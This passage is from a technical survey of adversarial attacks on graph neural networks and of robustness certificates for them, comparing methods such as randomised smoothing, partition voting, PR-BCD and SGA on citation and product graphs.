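Zügner and Günnemann also used the same bound in training, adding a penalty whenever the guaranteed margin of a node, labelled or unlabelled, fell below a chosen level. The table shows the percentage of nodes certified against 12 word changes within the part of the graph that affects the node's prediction. The attacker could change at most 1% of the vocabulary at any one node.

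| Graph | Nodes | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, robust training | Accuracy, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 3,312 | 17 | 76 | 67 → 68 |
| Cora-ML | 2,995 | 54 | 91 | 83 → 83 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 15 | 63 | 86 → 86 |

Robust training made a very large difference with almost no loss of accuracy. With ordinary training, Zügner and Günnemann also found word changes that flipped the prediction for about two-thirds of the nodes in Citeseer and a quarter in Cora-ML. Only about a sixth of the nodes in Citeseer and a fifth in Cora-ML were neither proven robust nor shown to be vulnerable, so the relaxation was fairly tight.

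Nodes of medium degree seemed to be the most robust. A node with few neighbours depends heavily on each of them, while one with many gives the attacker more places to change words. Almost all the Cora-ML nodes certified against 50 or more changes were in neighbourhoods where the model predicted the same class for at least 80% of nodes.

This is a strong result against a fairly weak attack, since changing words alone usually fails even without a defence.

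### Changed links

*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) gave the first certificate for link changes. It considers a model that uses links in a simple way. An ordinary neural network turns each node's own features into class scores H, and the prediction for a target node t is a weighted average of all nodes' scores.

The weights are personalised PageRank values. Imagine a walker who starts at t, follows a random link with probability α, and otherwise jumps back to t. The weight π(t)_v is the share of time the walker spends at node v. The margin between the target's class y and another class c is

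$$m_{y,c}(t) = \sum_v \pi(t)_v \left(H_{v,y} - H_{v,c}\right)$$

Changing links affects only the weights, so the attacker wants to redirect the walker towards nodes whose scores favour c. This is much like placing web links to raise a page's rank.

If the only limit is on the number of changes at each node, an algorithm can find the worst possible graph exactly and in reasonable time, so every node can be proved either safe or open to attack. A limit on the total number of changes makes the problem NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. For that case, Bojchevski and Günnemann computed a lower bound on the margin.

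The tests used Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed. In one setting, the attacker could change all but one of the links at every node at once, except for a fixed set of links that kept the graph connected. This attacker is much stronger than the one in Nettack. Far more nodes were provably safe when the attacker could only delete links than when it could also add them. Robust training against deletions raised the certified share by around 13%. Lowering α also helped, and reduced accuracy by no more than half a point.

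These proofs don't cover a GCN, which applies a ReLU between its two rounds of mixing. Zügner and Günnemann published a certificate for GCNs against link changes in 2020. But *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) reports that both link certificates work for only a small class of models and give looser guarantees when the attacker has a total budget but no limit per node.

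### Voting over noisy copies

In randomised smoothing, the defender makes many copies of the graph with random changes, runs the model on each, and predicts the class the model outputs most often. This doesn't require analysing the model itself. An attacker's few changes are mixed with many random ones, which limits their effect on the prediction.

Suppose the noise flips each entry of the data with probability 0.2, and the model assigns 95% of the noisy copies to the top class. If an attacker flips one entry, the share of copies containing the attacker's value for that entry rises from 20% to 80%. Among copies with the same value for that entry, the other entries are distributed as before, so the model assigns the same share of those copies to each class.

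In the worst case, all the votes the top class lost were among the 20% of copies that already had the attacker's value. Those lost votes were 5% of all copies, or a quarter of that group. After the attack, the group makes up 80% of the copies, so losing a quarter of it costs the top class 20% of the votes. The top class still wins at least 80%, which is a majority, so the prediction is certified.

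If the top class wins only 85% of the copies before the attack, it may have lost three-quarters of that group. After the attack it could win only 40% of all copies, so the guarantee fails. The prediction might still stay the same, since the real model may not reach this worst case.

The break-even point is 87.5%. For two adversarial flips the top class must win about 96.9% of the copies, and for three about 99.2%.

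This noise would ruin a graph because most pairs of nodes are not linked. Even a 1% chance of flipping each entry would add about 28 random links per node in Cora-ML, where the average node has fewer than six. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore used separate probabilities for deleting existing entries and adding new ones. They also made the calculation depend on the number of adversarial changes rather than the size of the graph. The table shows the effect for changes to the words in a GCN's input, measured by the largest certified number of changes, averaged over nodes.

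| Chance of removing a word | Chance of adding a word | Certified removals | Certified additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 60% | 1% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 80% | 1% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 80% | 0% | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The last row is the most relevant to links, since noise on a large graph can add hardly any. If the noise only removes entries, a clean copy never contains anything the attacker added, and the defender cannot tell how the model would vote on copies that do. The only votes to rely on are from copies where the noise happens to remove every addition. If the noise removes each entry with probability p₋, and the top class wins a share p of the clean copies, then after k additions its guaranteed share is

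$$p \cdot p_-^{\,k}$$

If the noise removes each link with probability p₋ = 0.8, the guaranteed vote share for the original prediction falls below one half at the fourth added link, even if the original vote was unanimous. To cover 13 added links, the noise would have to remove 95% of the links.

In the experiments, certificates were weaker for changes to links than for changes to words, and added links were the hardest to certify. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the three GNNs they tested was really robust, least of all to link changes.

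Smoothing works with any GNN, unlike the earlier methods, but the certificate applies only to the voting version of the model, so the defender has to use that version. The certificate is also estimated from a finite sample of noisy copies. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million copies and a 99% confidence level. They certified all the test nodes in Cora-ML in less than 25 minutes, and the largest graph they tried was PubMed.

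*GNNCert*, an earlier method for classifying whole graphs, replaces the noise with a fixed division of the graph into parts, each of which gets one vote. This makes the guarantee certain instead of very probable. *AGNNCert* (2025) builds on this to cover several kinds of change together.

### One altered graph for all nodes

Counting the nodes with individual certificates overstates what a global attacker can do, because it allows a different altered graph for each node.

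Suppose 100 nodes have separate neighbourhoods, each node's prediction is certified against any six changes in its neighbourhood, and the attacker can make 70 changes in total. Comparing each node's certificate with the full 70 changes certifies none of them. But the attacker needs at least seven changes in a neighbourhood to flip its node's prediction, so at most ten predictions can change and at least 90 will stay the same.

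*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) turned this reasoning into a linear program that also handles overlapping neighbourhoods. On Citeseer, the program raised the average certifiable budget from 7 to 351 removed words. The average weights each budget by the share of nodes certified at it. Each budget covers the whole graph, so 351 is about one word for every six papers. The calculation took 0.3 seconds on Citeseer and over five minutes on PubMed.

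The method can also add limits that the original certificates lack. When the attacker could delete 1,000 links in Cora-ML, an eighth of the total, allowing only one deletion per node more than doubled the share of predictions certified. Limiting the number of nodes the attacker controls also helped. Beyond a certain budget, further changes through the same few nodes could not endanger any more predictions. A limit like this seems to describe a fraudster with a handful of accounts better than a percentage of all links does.

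The gain disappears when the attacker can add links, because a new link can bring any node within reach of any other, so neighbourhoods are no longer separate. Schuchardt and colleagues left additions out of their experiments, although about four in five of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were additions.

### Poisoning and very wide networks

A poisoning certificate has to cover every model that training on altered data could produce. Nobody can retrain a network on every possible graph, so *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) replaces training with a set of equations.

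This is possible for extremely wide networks. As the layers grow wider, training becomes predictable from the neural tangent kernel, a table with one entry for each pair of nodes:

$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\left\langle \nabla_\theta f_\theta(i),\; \nabla_\theta f_\theta(j) \right\rangle\right]$$

The entry Q_ij measures how far a small training step on node j moves the prediction for node i, averaged over random starting weights. With a suitable loss, an infinitely wide network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a much older type of classifier. For two classes with labels y_i = ±1, the score for a test node t is

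$$f(t) = \sum_{i \text{ labelled}} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C$$

Training only has to find the numbers α_i, and known conditions describe the best ones exactly. At each labelled node, α_i is zero, at its maximum C, or somewhere between, and a different equation applies in each case. Gosch and colleagues used yes-or-no variables to encode which case applies, and bounded how far the attacker's feature changes could move each entry of Q. This gives a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem with good software for solving it. If the lowest score found by solving it still has the original sign, no permitted poisoning can change the prediction.

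This was the first certificate for GNNs against poisoned node features, and it also covers backdoors in the features. The guarantee is exact only for an infinitely wide network. The predictions of a real network whose narrowest layer has width h differ from those of the infinitely wide one by an amount that shrinks like ln h/√h. Up to a constant factor, the difference is 0.014 for a width of a million but 0.61 for a width of 32, the width of the GCN that Zügner and Günnemann certified. The certificate therefore provides little assurance about bank or research models of ordinary width.

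Sabanayagam and colleagues adapted the approach to false labels in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024). Changing labels does not change the kernel, so they could compute the worst case exactly, though again for infinitely wide networks. They found that using the graph's links improved robustness to false labels. Their method handles graphs up to about the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer, and the number of labelled nodes limits it more than the total number of nodes. With three cases per labelled node, 40 labels allow about 10¹⁹ combinations, so the software has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

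### Poisoning and votes over parts of the data

A simpler approach works for networks of any width. The defender divides the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and takes a majority vote. If each link or label belongs to only one part, one poisoned item can corrupt only one model. Each corrupted model can take a vote from the leading class and give it to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe against

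$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_{\text{first}} - n_{\text{second}}}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, apart from a small correction for ties. With 800 models, 600 votes for the leading class and 150 for the runner-up, r is 225. It can never be more than k/2, or 400 here, so a large budget requires many parts.

This works well for images. With 1,000 parts, earlier researchers certified 50% accuracy against 392 false labels on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 labelled training images. Graphs have far fewer labels and links to divide. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided Cora-ML's 843 training labels into 80 parts of about ten each, and accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single GCN.

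ST-GPA fills in what each part lacks. For labels, it spreads the few known ones along the links, trains a model, and adds that model's most confident predictions as extra labels. This brought accuracy back to around 80%, with a ceiling of 40 false labels, or about 5% of the total. On PubMed, with 500 parts, the ceiling was 250 of 5,915 labels. Certified accuracy falls steadily as the number of false labels approaches these ceilings.

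Link poisoning is much harder to certify. Splitting the links into 800 parts leaves each model with about ten of Cora-ML's 7,981 links. In ST-GPA, each model predicts the nodes' classes from this nearly empty graph. The method then adds links between nodes that the model confidently puts in the same class, and trains a second model on the expanded graph.

The final vote was about 76% accurate on Cora-ML, compared with 74% for a network that ignores links and so cannot be harmed by link tampering. The certificate therefore protects an advantage of about two points on this graph. ST-GPA also created nearly all the links that the final models use. There is more to protect on PubMed, where a network that ignores links is about ten points less accurate than a GCN.

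The earlier *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses voting to certify predictions against arbitrary changes to the training graph. When Gosch and colleagues ran its code with 60 parts, its certified accuracy under link changes was lower than the accuracy of a neural network that ignores links on every graph they tried.

They also compared ST-GPA with the exact label certificate on a two-class version of Cora-ML. With 5% of the labels false, the exact method certified 68.7% accuracy and ST-GPA 66.5%. With 10% false, the exact method certified 32.6% and ST-GPA 36.2%. The exact method can handle only 20 to 40 labels in such tests, so 10% means only two to four false labels.

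ST-GPA relies on linked nodes sharing a class. On synthetic graphs it began to help when about 60% of links joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. When an attack combined false labels and false links, the small citation graphs could be divided into only about ten parts, too few to give useful protection against even one change.

### Bounds on the average

Some researchers prove only a bound on expected robustness, which limits an attack's average effect over many inputs. If an attack provably moves a model's output by at most 0.1 on average, it can move the output by more than 0.5 for at most 20% of inputs, because otherwise the average would exceed 0.1.

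The theory behind GCORN, the defence that restricts a model's weights, gives bounds of this sort. They usually take little computation, because they depend on the size of the weights and don't require a search over altered graphs. But a bank could not use one to clear a particular account, because the bound doesn't show which accounts are in the vulnerable 20%. A bound can also be too loose to be informative, and the limit that Ennadir and colleagues proved is an extreme case.

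### How certified budgets compare with attacks

The proofs cover about as few link changes as attacks need to start working. With one added link, Nettack flipped about 30% of a GCN's predictions on Cora, and about three changes flipped the average target on Cora-ML. Smoothing that removes 80% of the links and adds none can guarantee a prediction against at most three added links, and only where the vote is nearly unanimous.

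For poisoning, ST-GPA's ceiling of 400 links on Cora-ML is almost the same as Metattack's 5% budget of 399. An undefended GCN was still about 75% accurate after that attack, which is roughly the accuracy of ST-GPA's vote before any attack. The two experiments used different numbers of labels, and a better attack might lower the GCN's accuracy further. Still, a defender who adopted the certified model would give up accuracy now for protection against attacks that nobody has found yet.

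It is also unclear how much the voting certificates understate real robustness. Gosch and colleagues tested graphs altered by Meta-PGD, the poisoning attack of Mujkanovic and colleagues, and the vote hardly changed. But the alterations were computed against a single GCN, so the attack was not adaptive. No one has a good method for attacking hundreds of separately trained models at once.

### Why large graphs are difficult to certify

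PubMed is the largest graph in these evasion experiments. Ogbn-arxiv has more than eight times as many nodes. ST-GPA's label certificate also ran on that graph, taking about 41 seconds per part, but its link certificate did not scale to a graph that large.

More computing power would only partly help. To cover a share Δ of a graph's E links, a voting method needs at least 2ΔE parts, which leaves each part with

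$$\frac{E}{2\Delta E} = \frac{1}{2\Delta}$$

links on average. At the usual 5% budget that is ten links, whether the graph has 8,000 links or 8 billion. On ogbn-arxiv it would also mean training about 117,000 models. At the 68 seconds per part that Gosch and colleagues measured with a light setting, one machine would need about three months.

A fixed number of changes is a more realistic budget for a large network, but size doesn't help much with that budget either. When a graph is split into k parts, the average node keeps 1/k of its links in each part, so the parts are just as sparse as those of a small graph unless the larger graph is also denser. However, a model can learn from 50 labels per part even if they are spread over a huge graph, so certificates against false labels have a better chance of reaching real applications than those against false links.

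Smoothing has a related problem on large graphs. With ten million nodes, even a one-in-a-million chance of adding each missing link would give every node about ten random links. The noise therefore has to consist almost entirely of deletions, which brings back the tight limit on how many added links the smoothing certificate can cover. The certificate for word changes avoids both problems because it examines only the nodes within two links of the target. That group is small on a sparse graph of any size, except around a hub, where it may include a large part of the network.

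## Experiments on graphs with hundreds of thousands of nodes or more

When Dai and colleagues introduced RL-S2V in 2018, they also attacked a GCN on a financial graph with 2,382,980 nodes, about 120 times as many as PubMed. The nodes are buyers, sellers and credit cards from one day of trading on an e-commerce site, with 8.1 million links between them. The GCN classified transactions as normal or abnormal.

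The attacker could delete one link within two steps of the target, as on the citation graphs. The table shows the GCN's accuracy in per cent on 812 nodes for which the attacker could query the model, then on 800 for which it could not.

| Attack | With queries | Without queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 91.9 |
| Random deletion | 87.4 | 90.8 |
| Gradient, with full access to the model | 86.3 | – |
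| RL-S2V | 85.4 | 89.1 |
| Best possible deletion | 85.2 | 88.9 |

The best possible deletion flipped about one in 26 correct predictions, compared with one in eight on Cora. Even without queries, RL-S2V did 93% as much damage as the best possible deletion, whereas on the citation graphs it did only half to two-thirds as much.

The size of the graph hardly affected the difficulty of the attack. A two-layer GCN's prediction for a node depends only on nodes within two links of it, and the average node here has 6.8 links, only slightly more than in Cora-ML. Possible causes of the lower damage include the larger number of training labels (317,041, compared with 140 for Cora) and the smaller number of classes (two instead of seven).

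The experiment also differs from real fraud. The attack could delete links but not add them, whereas a fraudster could easily make extra purchases but would have to undo a purchase to delete a link. Dai and colleagues also didn't report how many of the flips turned "abnormal" into "normal", the only kind a fraudster wants.

### SGA: attacking a small part of the graph

Adding links is harder to scale than deleting them, because any node in the graph could be at the other end. Li, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, reduced the problem by working on a small piece of the graph around the target. Their attack, SGA, has four steps:

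1. Train a surrogate model, softmax(ÂᵏXW), on the attacker's own computer. With k = 2 this is the same model that Nettack uses.
2. Cut out the nodes within k links of the target and add a set of candidate links.
3. Compute how the target's loss would change with each link in this subgraph.
4. Flip the link with the largest gradient, and repeat the last two steps until the budget runs out.

The gradient can vanish in the third step. If the surrogate gives the right class a probability close to 1, small changes to the links barely affect the loss, and the attacker can't tell which link is best to change. SGA therefore rescales the surrogate's scores to lower that probability.

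On PubMed, SGA did comparable damage to Nettack and ran up to 1,976 times as fast for direct attacks and up to 5,753 times as fast for attacks through other nodes. The largest graph in these tests had around 200,000 nodes.

### Why cross-entropy wastes the budget

SGA attacks one node at a time. A global attacker also has to choose which nodes to target, and Geisler and colleagues found that the usual loss leads to bad choices. Many earlier attacks, including Metattack, try to raise the average cross-entropy, which for a single node is −ln p, where p is the model's probability for the correct class. This loss has no upper limit, so an attacker can keep raising it by making the model more confident about errors it already makes.

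The two-class case shows how strong the effect is. Let m be the right class's score minus the other's, before softmax, so the right class has probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The table shows how fast each loss rises as m falls, which is roughly how much an attacker gains by lowering that node's m a little further.

| Node | p | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | Masked cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
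| Already wrong | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Barely right | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| Safely right | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to nodes that are already misclassified, where further changes can't lower accuracy. The Carlini–Wagner loss, which researchers borrowed from work on images, gives no weight to those nodes but weights all correctly classified nodes equally, however confident the prediction. In the worst case, an attack using this loss uses its whole budget on confident predictions without flipping any of them.

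Geisler and colleagues proposed the last two losses in the table. Masked cross-entropy is ordinary cross-entropy averaged over only the nodes that the model currently gets right. The tanh margin is

$$\tanh\left(\max_{c \neq y} z_c - z_y\right)$$

where z_y is the score of the right class. It is steepest where the two scores are equal and flattens out on both sides, so the attacker concentrates on nodes that are close to flipping.

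The waste also occurred in real attacks. With a budget of 1% of PubMed's links, attacks with cross-entropy loss made many of their changes to target nodes that the model had already misclassified. In some runs on other graphs, accuracy fell at first and then recovered almost to its original level while the loss kept rising. In a greedy attack on PubMed, replacing ordinary cross-entropy with masked cross-entropy doubled the drop in accuracy. The problem gets worse as the budget shrinks relative to the number of nodes, so the older losses probably made large graphs look safer than they were.

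Masked cross-entropy hardly helped projected gradient descent. Once a node is misclassified, its gradient is zero, so the link changes that caused the error gain no more weight. But the projection keeps subtracting the same amount from every possible change to stay within the budget. Those changes therefore lose weight until the node is classified correctly again, and the cycle repeats. The tanh margin loss is still steep just past the decision boundary, so the attack keeps pushing the node until it is far enough across to stay misclassified.

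Geisler and colleagues also proved that a greedy attacker with a suitable loss finds the best possible global attack if the attacked nodes' neighbourhoods do not overlap and the number of changes needed to flip a node depends only on its margin. The first assumption is plausible for a small budget on a large graph, but the second is a considerable simplification, because a node with many neighbours can take more changes to flip than one with few, even at the same margin.

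### PR-BCD: a random block of links at a time

A better loss doesn't solve the memory problem of storing a number for every pair of nodes. Geisler and colleagues' attack, projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), stores numbers for only a small random selection of pairs:

1. Draw a random block of b pairs of nodes and give each a flip probability of zero. The block has to be larger than the budget Δ.
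2. Run the model on the graph with these probabilities included. An absent link with probability 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a link, and an existing one as 0.7.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for the b pairs and adjust their probabilities to raise it.
4. Project the probabilities back to the budget, so that they add up to no more than Δ. Many drop to zero.
5. Keep the pairs with non-zero probabilities and replace the rest with new random pairs. If more than half of the block is non-zero, replace the weakest pairs until half of the block is new.
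6. Repeat from the second step. After a set number of rounds, stop drawing new pairs and fine-tune the probabilities of those that remain.
7. Take the probabilities from the round with the highest loss, and draw an actual set of changes from them that fits the budget.

The extra memory grows with b instead of with the square of the number of nodes. A greedy version, GR-BCD, flips the pairs with the largest gradients in each block and can use blocks smaller than the budget.

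PR-BCD searches only a small fraction of the graph's possible links. Ogbn-arxiv has about 14.3 billion pairs of nodes, so fifty blocks of a million pairs would cover at most 0.35% of them. The attack can still work because it doesn't depend on finding one particular link. If linking the target to any of a thousand papers would mislead the model equally well, finding a few of those links is enough.

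On Cora-ML, PR-BCD did as much damage as ordinary projected gradient descent, which searches over all pairs of nodes. With 10% of the links changed, PR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, and projected gradient descent lowered it to 66.2%. On larger graphs the block size mattered more, and small blocks needed more rounds to do the same damage. A failed PR-BCD attack on a very large graph is even weaker evidence of safety than a failed attack on Cora-ML, because the search covers a smaller share of the possible changes.

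Training a GCN on ogbn-arxiv and attacking it with 500 rounds of PR-BCD took less than two minutes in total.

### 2% of the links in ogbn-products

The largest global attack was on ogbn-products, a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, linked if customers bought them together. The attacker changed the graph after training and knew the model, all the links and the correct labels. Changing about 2% of the links brought the GCN's accuracy below 60%, the accuracy of a neural network that ignores the graph.

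The graph's stored list of links takes up 2.47 GB at 20 bytes per entry, so it has about 124 million entries. If the list contains each link once in each direction, the graph has about 62 million links, and 2% of them is about 1.2 million.

The attack changed 1.2 million links. Each link joins two products, so an average of about one link per product changed, while the average product has about 51 links. That was enough for the GCN to lose all the benefit of the graph, which is good evidence that the model is fragile. But no outsider could plausibly fake 1.2 million pairs of products bought together, so the result is poor evidence that anyone could exploit this fragility across the whole graph.

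Geisler and colleagues also tested their Soft Median defence, which was among the best models at every size. But they computed the changes for these global comparisons on an undefended GCN and transferred them to the defended models. The single-node results are a better test of Soft Median because those attacks used the defended model's own gradients.

### Single nodes in graphs of up to 111 million

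The largest graph, Papers100M, has 111 million papers, which is too many for an ordinary GCN, so Geisler and colleagues attacked PPRGo, which was designed for graphs of this size. Like the model in the first certificate for link changes, PPRGo weights other nodes by personalised PageRank, but it keeps only the most important nodes for each prediction and combines them in a single step.

An attacker who changes a target's links also changes its PageRank weights, and computing these normally means inverting a matrix with a row for every node. But new links into one node alter only one row of that matrix, so the standard Sherman–Morrison formula can give the new weights from the old ones. The attacker then uses the formula's gradient to choose links. One round of the attack on Papers100M took less than ten seconds and fitted on an 11 GB graphics card.

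The budget was a share of each target's degree, so Geisler and colleagues used Nettack's rule to choose 40 targets from nodes with enough links to allow at least one change. For poisoning, they retrained the model on the graph altered by the evasion attack. The table shows the percentage of attacks on a GCN that succeeded.

| Graph and attack | PR-BCD, ¼ of degree | PR-BCD, ½ of degree | SGA, ¼ of degree | SGA, ½ of degree |
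|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, evasion | 38 | 65 | 36 | 51 |
| Cora-ML, poisoning | 46 | 79 | 47 | 64 |
| Citeseer, evasion | 42 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| ogbn-arxiv, evasion | 92 | 100 | 58 | 90 |
| ogbn-arxiv, poisoning | 82 | 99 | 52 | 82 |

Changing a number of links equal to a quarter of a target node's degree was enough to flip the model's predictions for 92% of the targets in ogbn-arxiv but only 38% in Cora-ML. Undefended models on ogbn-products and Papers100M were similarly fragile. This attack budget is quite realistic on Papers100M, which has about 1.6 billion citations, or 15 per paper, so the attacker could change three or four links around an average paper.

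Soft Median greatly reduced the attacker's success rate on the largest graphs. The rate fell from about 90% to 30% on Papers100M with an attack budget of a quarter of the target's degree, and from about 90% to 1% on ogbn-products with a budget of half the degree. This fits the theory, since a median holds up until the fake neighbours outnumber the genuine ones, and the average product has 51 genuine neighbours, compared with fewer than six for a Cora-ML paper. However, the Papers100M result comes from only 40 targets among 111 million nodes, and the same group designed both the defence and the attack.

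### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

In *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) tested many attacks against many defences under one set of rules. Their five graphs range from the usual small size to more than half a million nodes.

| Graph | Nodes | Links | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| grb-cora | 2,680 | 5,148 | 3.8 |
| grb-citeseer | 3,191 | 4,172 | 2.6 |
| grb-flickr | 89,250 | 449,878 | 10.1 |
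| grb-reddit | 232,965 | 11,606,919 | 99.6 |
| grb-aminer | 659,574 | 2,878,577 | 8.7 |

The rules are meant to resemble an attack on a deployed system. The model trains on trusted data and then classifies nodes it has never seen. The attacker knows the whole graph and every label except those of the test nodes, but doesn't know the model or its defence and can query the model only a limited number of times. The attacker changes existing links in one version of the test and adds new nodes in the other, with limits on the number of new nodes and on their links and features.

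Zheng and colleagues point out that a defender in the KDD Cup contest could memorise the genuine nodes and so recognise the fake ones, a flaw that the inductive setting fixes.

The benchmark also splits the test nodes by degree. Zheng and colleagues removed the 5% of nodes with the fewest links and the 5% with the most, then divided the rest into three equal groups. The next table shows percentage accuracy on grb-aminer, the KDD Cup graph, before and after a TDGIA attack. GAT is the model that learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

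| Target nodes | GAT | GAT, adversarial training | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low degree | 59.9 → 42.4 | 59.7 → 59.5 | 59.1 → 52.4 |
| Medium degree | 68.4 → 62.5 | 68.3 → 68.4 | 67.2 → 65.3 |
| High degree | 75.8 → 75.0 | 75.9 → 75.8 | 73.7 → 73.2 |

The undefended GAT lost more than 17 points on low-degree nodes and less than one on high-degree nodes. The effect of degree may be even larger, because the split excludes the best-connected nodes, which Zheng and colleagues considered too hard to attack.

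Adversarial training, including training on graphs with injected nodes, and layer normalisation both beat the specialised defences. Layer normalisation rescales each node's numbers between layers, which limits the effect of extreme features. Of the three specialised defences in the benchmark, only RGCN could run on the large graphs, because SVD-GCN and GNNGuard needed full matrices.

The benchmark does not show that adversarial training solves the problem, because the attackers computed their changes on a surrogate without knowing the defence. Adapting the attacks to the defence could change the result, since TDGIA looked weak against similarity filters until Chen and colleagues adapted it. The rankings of models and defences also changed from one graph to the next. As Ngo and colleagues note, the benchmark leaves out poisoning and attacks on single chosen nodes.

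### A 2026 defence tested with DICE

Strong attacks on large graphs have existed since 2021, but researchers don't always test new defences against them. *RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator on the attacked graph, uses it to create extra labelled nodes with links, and adds these to the training data. The paper tests this defence on four small graphs against Metattack, Nettack, projected gradient descent, and versions of Metattack adapted to the defence.

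The experiments on ogbn-arxiv and Reddit used only an improved version of the simple DICE heuristic, because the other three attacks didn't scale. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Graph | Links changed | GCN | GCN with RGDM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-arxiv | 0% | 72.8 | 74.5 | 1.7 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 10% | 62.3 | 64.5 | 2.3 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 20% | 55.0 | 56.2 | 1.2 |
| Reddit | 0% | 93.5 | 95.4 | 1.9 |
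| Reddit | 10% | 82.6 | 84.7 | 2.1 |
| Reddit | 20% | 74.5 | 76.0 | 1.5 |

On both graphs, the gain was smaller with 20% of the links changed than with none. RGDM seems to improve the GCN slightly in general, and there is little sign here that it resists attacks. The gains are also about as large as the variation between runs.

DICE is a poor substitute for a gradient attack. Geisler and colleagues found that PR-BCD did much more damage than plain DICE to single nodes in ogbn-products and Papers100M. The budgets were also very large, with 20% of Reddit's links amounting to about 2.3 million. Wang and colleagues could have run PR-BCD on ogbn-arxiv in minutes, which would have been a much more informative test.

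### A fixed budget or a share of the degree

The Graph Robustness Benchmark suggests that well-connected nodes are hard to attack, and Ngo and colleagues report that attacks become less effective as degree rises. But Geisler and colleagues found their large graphs extremely fragile, even though large graphs are often denser than Cora. Much of this apparent conflict comes from how the experimenters set the attack budget.

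In the earlier averaging example, the target and its genuine neighbours each score +1 and every hostile neighbour scores −4. With 20 genuine neighbours and k hostile ones, the average is

$$\frac{21 - 4k}{21 + k}$$

After five hostile links, the average is 1/26, or about 0.04, and the prediction is still correct. A sixth lowers the average to −3/27, or about −0.11, which flips the prediction. The table repeats the calculation for other degrees.

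| Genuine neighbours | Hostile links needed | Budget of five links | Budget of half the degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Flips | Flips (1 link) |
| 20 | 6 | Holds | Flips (10 links) |
| 50 | 13 | Holds | Flips (25 links) |
| 100 | 26 | Holds | Flips (50 links) |

The same model on the same graph can therefore look safe in one study and fragile in another.

The flipped prediction for the node with 20 neighbours is also a real error. Its genuine neighbours still outnumber the adversarial ones by more than three to one, so the best classifier on Gosch and colleagues' synthetic graphs would almost certainly keep the original prediction.

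Setting the budget as a share of the degree also makes results harder to compare across graphs. A quarter of the degree is one link for a Cora-ML paper with four to seven links, but three links for the average ogbn-arxiv paper, which has about 14. Comparing the success rates of 38% and 92% therefore partly means comparing one-link attacks with three-link attacks.

When the budget is a fraction of a node's degree, rounding also makes low-degree nodes harder to flip than better-connected ones. Suppose each hostile node scores −4.5 and the budget is a quarter of the target's degree. A node with four neighbours needs two hostile links to flip, but the budget allows only one. A node with 20 neighbours needs five, which the budget allows.

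This doesn't account for the result on ogbn-arxiv. Three changes is fewer than Nettack's budget for a paper with two links, and Nettack also needed about three to flip an average target on Cora-ML. Against an attacker who knows the model, a paper of average degree in ogbn-arxiv is evidently no safer than one in Cora-ML. Degree should protect nodes with 50 or 100 links more, if the attacker has a fixed number of accounts, such as a fraudster with five. That condition may not hold for someone who can buy thousands of fake followers.

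The benchmark's attackers also had to spread their changes over many targets. Its injection rules follow the KDD Cup, where TDGIA could add less than one link per target. Such an attack is much weaker on any one node than three links chosen for that node.

### When PR-BCD beats SGA and when it doesn't

In Geisler and colleagues' experiments on ogbn-arxiv, PR-BCD succeeded in 92% of attacks and SGA in 58% when each attack could change a number of edges up to a quarter of the target node's degree. PR-BCD computed its changes on the victim model itself, while SGA computed them on its linear surrogate and transferred them to the GCN.

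In the same study, Geisler and colleagues also attacked SGC, the linear model that SGA uses as its surrogate, which allows an estimate of how much this mattered. Against SGC on ogbn-arxiv, SGA succeeded 83% of the time and PR-BCD 91%, a gap of 8 points. The gap was 34 points when SGA had to transfer its changes to a different model. Most of PR-BCD's advantage therefore seems to come from attacking the actual model rather than a surrogate. Geisler and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from its freedom to choose links outside the target's neighbourhood.

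Ngo and colleagues removed that advantage by giving PR-BCD a fixed surrogate too. The table shows the percentage of predictions that each evasion attack flipped by changing a single link.

| Graph and victim | PR-BCD, fixed surrogate | SGA |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 32.1 | 26.3 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 34.5 | 23.5 |
| Cora, GNNGuard | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| Citeseer, GNNGuard | 3.1 | 4.0 |

PR-BCD was still the stronger attack on an ordinary GCN, but SGA was slightly stronger on GNNGuard. The ranking on each model was the same under poisoning. The differences on GNNGuard are smaller than the variation between runs, so they are better read as a tie than as an advantage for SGA.

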